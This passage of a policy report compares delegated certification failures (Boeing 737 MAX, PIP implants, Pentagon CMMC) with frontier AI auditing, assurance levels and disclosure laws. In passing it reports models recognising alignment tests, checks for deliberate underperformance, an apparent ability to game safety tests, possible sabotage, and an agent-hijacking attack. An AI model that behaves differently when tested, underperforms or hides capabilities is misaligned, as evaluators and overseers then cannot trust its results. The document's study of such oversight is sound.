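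The older rules work best where people agree on how to measure what matters. Chemists can measure diethylene glycol in a syrup, and engineers can test a network connection, so isolation is one of the easier AI claims to check. A claim that a model doesn't scheme is much harder. Part 21 doesn't allow dedication for a plant item if verifying its critical characteristics requires inspections during design and manufacture. A model's hidden tendencies seem to fall into this category, because tests of the finished model can't yet rule them out.

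Appendix B requires indirect control of products that nobody can usefully inspect, by monitoring the methods, equipment and people that produce them. For a frontier model, that would mean monitoring its training as it happens, which requires access that only the developer can give.

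## Delegated certification in aviation, medical devices and defence contracting

Unlike a nuclear operator, which can choose its suppliers and test their parts instead of trusting a certificate, airline passengers and hospital patients depend on regulators. Those regulators often leave much of the certification to the manufacturer's own staff or to a firm the manufacturer pays. The US military went further and for years accepted its contractors' own claims about their cybersecurity. All three arrangements failed, though at different points, and attempts to fix them have had mixed results.

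### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the US, but it doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner. Under Organization Designation Authorization, it lets a manufacturer run a unit of employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. The manufacturer first submits plans that list the safety rules a design must meet and the tests or analyses that will show it does. The FAA decides which approvals to keep for itself. For the rest, a member of the unit reviews the evidence and signs a statement that the design complies. The FAA supervises the unit and issues the final certificate.

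The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of the 737, on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two of the aircraft crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that all 346 people on board died.

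The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was already high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. The version Boeing first described to the FAA worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the aircraft's nose up or down, about four times as far. A reading from a single sensor could now activate MCAS, and in both crashes a wrong reading caused it to push the nose down repeatedly.

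Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the extension of MCAS, but the group that decided what pilots had to learn did not. That group agreed to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training, so the airlines' manuals and courses didn't explain the system. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

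*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes another omission. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about a 2012 simulator test but didn't report it to the agency. In that test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

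The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, which blames the FAA as well as Boeing. Because the report is partisan, it calls for some caution, but Boeing's admissions support its main charge, that the company concealed information. The people best placed to pass that information on depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

Congress addressed both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can control a safety-critical function without a pilot's command, and report later changes. They face civil penalties if they knowingly leave something out. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and the act forbids supervisors to interfere with those employees' work. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical feature, it must check the manufacturer's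 assumptions about how pilots will react.

The conflict of interest has shrunk but not gone away. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had given managers fewer chances to retaliate, but that they could still do so, particularly through salaries and layoff rankings.

It's harder to tell whether the disclosure rule works, because successful violations go undetected. In the best-known failure since then, in January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed inadequate training and supervision in Boeing's factory, and named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor. This was a manufacturing failure, so it doesn't test the new rules on design approval, but it shows the FAA was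 still missing serious problems at a company it was watching closely.

The FAA has since tried a promising compromise for the certificate that each aircraft needs before delivery. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the others. If the inspectors keep finding faults and Boeing's staff rarely do, the FAA will have reason to check whether Boeing's staff are missing them.

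### Eight announced visits to an implant factory

In the EU, notified bodies certify the riskier medical devices. National authorities approve these organisations, many of which are private firms, but the manufacturer chooses and pays the one that certifies its device. For breast implants, the notified body examined the design file and the manufacturer's quality system, issued a certificate, and returned for periodic inspections, but did not test every batch.

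Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, used the German inspection firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff used the warnings to hide the cheap industrial silicone they were putting into implants instead of the approved medical gel. By the time the French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, surgeons had fitted the company's implants in hundreds of thousands of women worldwide.

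Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, according to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. This kind of check can be simple. If a factory sells 1,000 implants that each need 300 grams of gel, it should have bought at least 300 kilograms. If its invoices show only 100 kilograms, an inspector has found a problem without opening an implant.

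The German court hearing the case asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical devices directive required. The Court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But a notified body that had evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Henderson Chambers' *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (2017) calls this a "duty to be alert", and notes that the duty extends to restricting or withdrawing the certificate.

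This may be a fair reading of the directive, but it's a poor way to catch fraud. A notified body had to investigate once it had grounds for suspicion, but it didn't have to do the routine checks most likely to produce those grounds. It therefore had fewer duties when a manufacturer hid its fraud well.

The ruling also left compensation to national law. The law firm Bristows explains that the directive itself gave patients no direct or unrestricted claim against a notified body. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A notified body's liability to patients for the same inspection could therefore differ between countries.

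In 2013, the European Commission had already begun to address the lack of surprise checks by recommending that notified bodies make an unannounced audit at least once every three years. In the recommendation, available on the legal database Lexaris, the Commission noted that notified bodies had interpreted the existing rules differently and said it aimed to correct the most frequent shortcomings.

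The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which replaced the directive, made surprise audits compulsory but allowed longer gaps between them. A notified body must carry out one at random at least every five years and must not tell the manufacturer the planned date. It must also test a sample of devices from the factory or the market to check that they match the approved design. Routine audits continue every year.

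Surprise visits partly fix what failed at PIP, since hiding barrels of silicone for a visit on a known date is much easier than hiding them every day for years. But if surprise visits are five years apart, a fraud that starts at a random moment will run for two and a half years on average before the next one. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, although they can't apply to two at once for the same assessment.

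In December 2025, the Commission proposed a broad simplification of the regulation that would reduce routine surveillance. Any version that limited surprise visits to manufacturers already under suspicion would undo much of the reform, because TÜV Rheinland had little reason to suspect PIP from its paperwork.

### Cybersecurity on the contractor's word

The US military gives private contractors sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. Their contracts require them to protect it under NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 security requirements. For years, the government mostly relied on contractors to report whether they met the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits assessors for the newer certification system, argues that self-assessment has failed among defence contractors. It has an interest in saying so, but the Pentagon's inspector general also found in 2019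 that contractors didn't consistently apply the required controls.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to replace some of these self-assessments with outside checks. It has three levels, and which one applies depends on how sensitive the information is. The table, based on the National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*, compares the original plan with what Pentagon offices may require now.

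| Level | Information | Original plan | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information, such as technical drawings | Self-assessment for some contracts, an accredited outside assessor for others | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | Some of the most sensitive unclassified information | Assessment by a government centre | No Level 3 assessment |

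The Pentagon planned to introduce these checks in four phases, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025. Outside certification at Level 2 was due to follow on 10 November 2026, then Level 3 in 2027 and the full programme in 2028.

On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the outside checks, which were due to start in four months, and all later milestones. The Pentagon's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) justified the suspension by saying that prohibitive costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Suppliers had also complained of long waits for an assessor, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. On 3 September, contracting officers were told in a memo to remove the third-party requirement from open solicitations and existing contracts.

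A task force then outlined short- and medium-term steps, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October. One option was to restart outside certification for a narrower group of contractors, but Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* stressed that the steps were recommendations and that the Pentagon had not set a new deadline. The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on 18 November. At the start of December 2026, self-assessments therefore remain in place, and no date has been announced for the outside checks that were meant to replace many of them.

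The case for the pause is weaker than the headline costs suggest. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* gives the government's estimates for small businesses as $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. The two groups of companies may differ, but the figures suggest that roughly two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor. Much of that presumably pays for security that the contracts already required. Still, an extra $200,000 is a lot for a small supplier. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of one five-person company told the subcommittee he had been quoted just under $200,000 for Level 2 preparation, the assessment and any necessary fixes. He asked the Pentagon to focus the rules on the information that matters rather than lower the standard.

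Some companies still want the outside check. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, in which 78.2% of contractors were continuing towards certification or had already reached Level 2. Only 10.6% of subcontractors said the larger contractors they supply had paused the requirement. Redspin's respondents may be unusually keen on certification, but a large contractor has good reason to want more than a supplier's word if a leak there could expose its own designs.

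McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) notes that contractors can still be sued under the False Claims Act during the pause. The Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a manager who signs a security assessment without checking it may be liable even without knowing it was false. Employees can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

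In November 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that they lacked required security plans and controls and submitted inaccurate assessments of their own security, but not that anyone had broken into their systems. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but it shows that an allegedly false assessment can be expensive even when no breach is alleged.

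The claims went back to January 2018, so the government kept paying for years before it recovered anything. Penalties deter only contractors who think they might get caught. If skipping the controls saves a company $400,000 and getting caught costs it $2 million, skipping them saves money on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. Outside assessments would have raised that chance. Without them, the government depends heavily on whistleblowers and its own occasional checks.

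### The same weak points in AI evaluation

The MCAS case closely resembles a problem that AI evaluators already have. The FAA's training group approved its report based on an earlier, weaker version of the software, much as an evaluator can clear a checkpoint that the developer then trains further. METR's questionnaires help, but they cover only what METR thinks to ask. The 2020 act makes the manufacturer responsible for disclosure. An AI developer under a similar duty would have to tell its evaluators about any change between test and release that could affect their findings, such as further training, a new tool or a weaker filter.

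An AI developer's own safety staff are in much the same position as the Boeing employees, except that they usually have no public authority to withhold an approval. Embedded evaluators are better protected, since Anthropic can't cut the salaries of METR's staff or lay them off first, although it can decline to renew their access. Employees who talk to evaluators would benefit from a ban on interference like the act's. It might not have stopped OpenAI from dismissing three safety researchers, but an outside body that enforced it could have examined the evidence that OpenAI won't publish.

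Surprise checks are rarer in AI than in medical devices, and they may be as necessary for models as for companies. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test misleads the evaluator, as PIP's staff misled TÜV Rheinland. The nearest equivalent of an unannounced visit is to examine a random sample of the model's real use, where there is no test to recognise. To check the company, an embedded evaluator could ask for the monitoring logs from a randomly chosen day, or set off a harmless alarm without warning the staff who should respond. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo leaves less room for such checks than METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

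Evaluators should do some deep checks at random, even at a developer with a clean record, rather than wait for suspicion, which *Schmitt* allowed. Anthropic, for example, began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed an incident.

AI evaluation also lacks a reliable penalty for false assurances. The False Claims Act could apply if a developer lied about a model's safety to win payment from the US government, but it wouldn't cover the same lie in a public system card. Any penalty requires a specific statement and someone who made it, so informal assurances are much harder to penalize. For instance, a named officer could sign a statement that the released model is the one that was tested, and accept liability if the statement is knowingly or recklessly false.

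Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could hold careless auditors to account. The expense that stalled CMMC would be a minor obstacle, because $600,000 is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. Waiting for assessors would be a bigger obstacle, because there are so few qualified AI evaluators. Requirements that depend on purchasing policy are also easy to withdraw. After spending years developing its outside checks, the Pentagon ordered their removal from contracts less than two months after announcing the pause.

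## Levels of assurance for claims about frontier AI

Two auditors can both report finding no problems at an AI company, even if one spent three weeks testing a single model and the other spent a year reading logs and interviewing staff. Readers need to know how thorough the audit was. Accountants tell them by stating a standard level of assurance, and some AI researchers have proposed a more detailed set of levels for frontier developers.

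### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants check many statements besides financial accounts, such as a company's published carbon emissions. The international standard for this work, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), defines two levels of assurance, neither of which eliminates the risk of approving a materially false statement. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce that risk to an "acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk, but the work must still meaningfully raise readers' confidence.

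Suppose a developer claims that its staff review every alert from its monitoring system within 24 hours. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the head of monitoring, read the written procedure and check 10 alerts. If 2% of alerts were late, a random sample of 10 would have an 82% chance of including none of them. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would first work out how the claim could be false, for instance because someone can delete alerts or edit their timestamps. The auditor would then test the controls that should prevent this and check perhaps 200 alerts, which would reduce the chance of missing every late one to below 2%.

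An auditor's conclusion must reflect the work behind it. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, provides sample wording for both levels of assurance. In a limited assurance report, the auditor concludes that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate that the claim is materially misstated. In a reasonable assurance report, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the claim "is reasonably stated". The auditor must also state in a limited assurance report that it provides substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance report would.

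An auditor giving limited assurance must still follow up on warning signs. If one of the 10 alerts looks late, the auditor must keep investigating until it is clear whether the claim is materially wrong.

At both levels, the auditor asks the company to state in writing that it has provided all the relevant information it knows of. The auditor must compare this statement with the other evidence and consider whether the people making it are likely to know the facts. If the company refuses, the auditor must reconsider how far to trust everything else the company provided. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

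ICAEW explains why limited assurance works better for some subjects than others. When an auditor reviews a listed company's half-year accounts, questioning managers and comparing figures with earlier ones can be enough, because the auditor already knows the company from its annual audit. The same methods provide less assurance about a carbon footprint, which may come from one employee's spreadsheet. Most AI safety claims are more like the carbon footprint, since few evaluators have years of audited records to compare them with.

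### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a whole company. The paper focuses on companies because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead readers about the developer's overall risks. For example, a developer might guard its main product well but give one customer a version with weaker filters, or secure its public service while leaving its model weights exposed.

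| Level | Scope and duration | Access | What auditors take on trust | Deception it would withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, filters on or off, written reasoning, some internal documents and key staff | Most of what the company tells them | No deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months | Grey-box access, samples of training data and logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff from several departments | That their samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Selective reporting of good results, but not sophisticated fraud |
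| AAL-3, high | The whole company, for years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | That nobody has an evasion method unknown to the experts who designed the checks | Determined and well-funded deception, including fairly small secret runs |

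An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. But the auditor mostly has to trust the company's claim that it follows its policies. An AAL-1 auditor reviewing Anthropic's hacking tests in early 2026 could easily have repeated the company's belief that its test environments were offline.

At AAL-2, auditors use the company's documents to decide where to look but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun some of the company's tests, check whether staff followed the release procedure, and confirm that the tested model is the one in use. They also check most or all of the company's safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the company manages a risk adequately.

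From AAL-3 upwards, auditors assume the company may be lying. One of their tools is compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with what its known projects used. A company that runs 100,000 chips for 30 days has 72 million chip-hours available. If its records account for only 60 million, the other 12 million could have been used for a large undisclosed training run. But retraining an existing model for a dangerous task might take only 720 chip-hours, or 0.001% of the total, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary rounding errors. AAL-4 is meant to catch runs closer to that size, using records that nobody can alter unnoticed and checks on the chips themselves.

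Brundage and colleagues based AAL-4 partly on the verification of arms control agreements. They suggest it may eventually be necessary for checking a safety agreement between the US and China, where each side would expect the other to look for ways to cheat.

The independence rules also get stricter at each level. AAL-1 auditors disclose conflicts of interest in the usual way. AAL-2 adds accreditation and cooling-off periods. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement.

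### Why the paper recommends AAL-1 and AAL-2

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest the most advanced developers could be defined as companies that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

The paper recommends starting with AAL-1 because auditors can already do it and it gives readers more than a company's self-assessment. It acknowledges that some other fields would not call such limited work an audit. AAL-2 costs more but can expose carelessness and selective reporting, which an AAL-1 auditor would often miss. The paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible, so it calls for research and pilots on both.

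The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an audit at either of the upper levels several million dollars a year. It argues that a cheaper audit can be enough when a wrong conclusion would do little harm. But a wrong conclusion about a leading developer could do enormous harm, and several million dollars a year is a small expense for such a company. A better reason than cost not to demand AAL-3 from these companies immediately is that nobody could yet deliver it.

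### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no meaningful help with making a biological weapon. The claim could be true because the model lacks the knowledge, or because safeguards stop people from getting it. In the second case, the claim depends on nobody obtaining a version without the safeguards. The developer needs to specify which safeguards the claim assumes, whether it covers help for a novice or for a trained biologist, and how much help counts as meaningful.

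| Level | Evidence the auditor would want | What would remain unverified |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Virology tests and expert-written scenarios, with and without safeguards, and attempts to get past the filters | Whether more effort would bring out more help, and whether every user gets the same filters |
| AAL-2 | Reruns of the developer's biology tests, a search of sampled training data, checks for deliberate underperformance, proof that the tested model is the released one | Versions and data outside the samples, and anything the company hides well |
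| AAL-3 | Tests of every version, including any for biology customers, alerts when a filter changes, computing records, checks on who could steal the weights | Small secret training runs, and monitoring that someone has tampered with |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections that would reveal a secretly retrained or unfiltered copy | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

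At AAL-1, the auditor could report only that a few weeks of testing had found no evidence of meaningful help. Such a result can depend heavily on the effort put into testing. In a hacking example from OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations, performance rose by up to 59% when UK AISI let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and it was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI says that evaluators should describe such a score as a lower bound. If biology tests behave similarly, an auditor with a small budget could find no evidence of meaningful help even when a patient attacker could get a great deal of it.

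A flaw can also look harmless until someone studies it for longer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, it combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An auditor who ran out of time after the first analysis would have reported both flaws as harmless. Someone who tests biology safeguards can also dismiss a flaw too early.

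At AAL-2, the auditor would also check whether the model was hiding its knowledge. Apollo Research ran a similar check on GPT-5.5, in a test where the model understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% in versions of the test without that pressure. The correct answers are reassuring, though they don't show how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

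The levels above AAL-2 do the most to address secrecy. They would help if the developer had secretly given a drug company an unfiltered version or left the weights where a thief could copy them. This matters a lot for claims about biological weapons, because a malicious user with a single unfiltered copy could avoid the public version's safeguards.

Even an honest developer can be wrong about whether its tests predict what happens in a laboratory. A model might score well on virology questions but be little use to a novice who can't keep cells alive, or score badly but still help by spotting mistakes in a photograph of an experiment. Researchers could test this more directly by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks and letting half of the novices use the model. But developers could not run a large enough trial for every release. If 5% of people would succeed alone and 10% with the model,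 a trial would need about 870 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

For this claim, AAL-4 could give very high confidence that the developer ran the tests it described and hid nothing, but the tests might still be a poor measure of the danger. A single AAL number doesn't separate the quality of the tests from the honesty of the developer, so an audit report should rate each on its own.

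### Grades, certificates and the state of the science

Early on, the UK AI Security Institute held that the science of evaluation was too young for models to be certified as safe. Its more recent work, including a list of ways it might have missed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, is consistent with that caution.

This view conflicts less with graded audits than it first appears to, because an assurance level indicates how thorough an audit was, whereas a safety certificate means that the product passed. An auditor can honestly assign a low assurance level to a three-week test, even if nobody could honestly certify a model based on it.

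People may mistake the grade for a certificate. A developer could put "independently audited to AAL-1" on a product page, and few customers would know that the auditor had believed most of what the company said. As a partial remedy, every AAL-1 report could include a compulsory sentence, like the one in accountants' limited assurance reports, saying that the auditor did not look for deliberate concealment.

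As with accreditation, auditors could start with claims they already know how to check, such as which model a developer released and whether a manager approved it, without waiting for the whole field to mature.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) argues that third-party assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work, because a company's own teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders bring specialist expertise and independent methods. This is true, and graded audits would also draw on the company's own tests and documents. But it doesn't help anyone decide how much outside work is enough. A developer that hired one evaluator for three days could claim to have complemented its internal work. The Forum's report doesn't cover broader auditing practice, so the Forum doesn't argue for or against assurance levels there.

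OpenAI is willing to let the state recognise evaluators. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane announced the company's support for California's SB 813 and AB 1405 while they were still bills. Neither law provides for certifying a model as safe, so this support doesn't conflict with the institute's caution.

### OpenAI's principles for assessments

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI published its priorities and principles for third-party assessments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the document starts from the safety claim, which OpenAI defines as a specific assertion about a model's safety that evidence can test. The claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions, and its limits. OpenAI wants each safety case to combine such claims and state the remaining risk.

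OpenAI names four areas for outside work:

- **Safety cases.** Assessors examine whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the case, and whether training rewards deception.
- **Safeguards.** Assessors with grey-box access try to get past the protections against misuse in hacking and biology, and test how well the company contains its agents.
- **Dangerous capabilities.** Assessors measure what models can do in chemistry, biology, hacking and improving AI itself.
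- **Incidents.** Assessors investigate serious cases of misaligned behaviour.

The principles summarised in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* include jointly defined and agreed claims, proportionate access, transparent methods, competent and independent assessors, and responsible publication. Access is subject to legal, security and intellectual property limits. Developers get time to fix problems before publication and may request redactions.

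The 2026 document goes well beyond the principles OpenAI published in November 2025. Under those principles, OpenAI offered access by default to models intended for public or production use, and deeper access when an evaluation needed it. The 2026 document also covers training and models that only OpenAI's staff use, which matters because several of the year's worst incidents happened before any release.

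Testing agreed claims with proportionate access is suitable for AAL-1 and much of AAL-2, and a precise claim about biological weapons is easier to test than a vague one. At AAL-3, however, the auditor must be able to examine anything that causes concern, even if the company didn't agree to it in advance. If an auditor testing biology safeguards noticed that the model's weights were poorly protected, OpenAI's principles wouldn't clearly entitle them to investigate.

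OpenAI also expects assessors to take different parts of a safety case, according to their expertise. This makes good use of scarce specialists, but somebody still has to combine the parts. One assessor could approve the filters and another the security of the weights without either noticing that a customer was using an unfiltered version. Brundage and colleagues would give this job to a lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the overall conclusion. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessors appears to have that role.

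Giving developers time to fix problems before publication is reasonable, particularly for flaws that attackers could use. But the final report should describe what the assessors found before the fixes. A developer that repairs ten serious flaws after an audit differs from one that had none, because the flaws are evidence of how well its earlier checks worked.

### Whether the upper levels are attainable

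Auditors can already reach AAL-1, the proposed minimum, when developers give them enough time, but this isn't yet routine. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received much of the technical access that AAL-1 requires, including the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's answers to questions about its key claims. But SecureBio had four days to test Astra on biology, well short of the few weeks that AAL-1 normally takes.

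Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by about the middle of 2026. METR's arrangement at Anthropic now comes closest to it, and shows that a developer can permit this depth of access. But METR specialises in the risk of losing control of AI, so its work can't provide AAL-2 assurance about biological weapons. SecureBio, which covers biological weapons, is in Anthropic's lowest access tier.

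For claims about whether models subvert control, Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI meets AAL-2 in duration and in parts of its access. OpenAI's protocols for the embedded assessments also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which AAL-2 requires. But AAL-2 calls for interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams, and OpenAI decides in advance which staff Apollo can freely talk to. AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, and frontier AI has no full accreditation scheme yet.

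Staffing would be a problem above AAL-2. Apollo's pilot takes about 24 person-months for one kind of risk at one company. At that rate, covering four kinds of risk at five developers once a year would take 480 person-months, or 40 people working full-time. The field could probably manage that, though it would leave little time for anything else. Keeping a team of six in place all year for each risk at each developer, as AAL-3 might require, would take 120 people. Three separate sets of teams for AAL-4 would take 360, many of them with rare skills in biology, hacking or chip design.

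AI could do some of this work, but it isn't yet reliable enough to replace many auditors. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who used AI agents to examine the Hugging Face attack, wrote in a passage quoted by Mother Jones that the agents' analyses "were often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also admitted that he lacked good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together. Continuous monitoring at AAL-3 would involve far more records than that investigation did.

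The paper suggested that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. That now looks optimistic, because no developer has publicly given an auditor authority to examine any system or decision it chooses. Even METR's agreement at Anthropic excludes some material. However, METR already meets one of the hardest conditions, since it takes no payment from the companies it assesses.

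AAL-4 needs technology that nobody has shown working at full scale. Brundage and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI ran evaluations in secure enclaves, but the trial covered only small systems outside normal operation. Their tentative date for AAL-4 was late 2027. Auditors would need to extend such tools across a frontier developer's data centres, then have skilled attackers try to defeat them, before a suspicious government could reasonably rely on the result.

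## What laws and public commitments require

No law requires a frontier developer to reach a particular assurance level. As of December 2026, neither federal law nor the three state laws on frontier AI require American developers to have outsiders test a model before release. In the EU, the requirement for outside testing comes from a voluntary code.

Some rules call for an evaluation of the model, and others call for a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer followed its own policy. A developer with a weak policy can pass this audit even if its model is dangerous.

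A check before each release can keep a dangerous model from the public, but an annual audit may come much too late to do that. If a developer releases a model in January and its auditor reports the following March, people will have been using the model for 14 months.

The table compares the main instruments. The FRONTIER Act is only a bill.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Outside check before release | Who chooses the evaluator | Access due | What the public gets | On breach |
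|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | No, internal tests are enough | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | Only to the Commission and its experts | Nothing on evaluations | Fines up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign its safety chapter | Yes, with two exceptions | The developer | Adequate model access, information and time | Summaries, in some cases | No separate penalty, but the AI Act still applies |
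| California SB 53, in force | Developers with revenue above $500 million | No | The developer, if it uses one | None | Safety framework and a report at release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | No | The developer, if it uses one | None | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Much the same developers | No, an annual compliance audit | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
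| White House Accord | Six companies | Timing not specified | The company | Not specified | Nothing required | No penalty |
| Government testing agreements | Developers that agree | Yes | The government does the testing | Negotiated | Varies | No public penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above two spending and revenue thresholds | No, annual audits and, for the largest, reports every six months | The developer, from licensed firms for the largest | Materials, records, staff and systems | Redacted reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

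### When the EU Code requires an outside evaluator

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, but its own staff can do all of the evaluation.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard for companies that sign its safety chapter. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs describe the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

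The Code's systemic risks include help with biological weapons and loss of control. A signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for such risks, in addition to its own tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), there are only two exceptions:

- **Similar safety.** The developer has shown that the model is comparably safe to another.
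- **No evaluator.** The developer can't secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

A developer can use the similar-safety exception only if the new model does no better on relevant benchmarks than a model that has already gone through a full risk assessment, and has no known differences from it that could raise the risk. The exception makes sense for a minor update, but benchmarks can miss a change in behaviour, such as Fable 5.2's apparent new ability to game safety tests.

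The Code's example of an adequate search under the no-evaluator exception is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluator can still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, developers may often use this exception in good faith, particularly if several release models in the same month.

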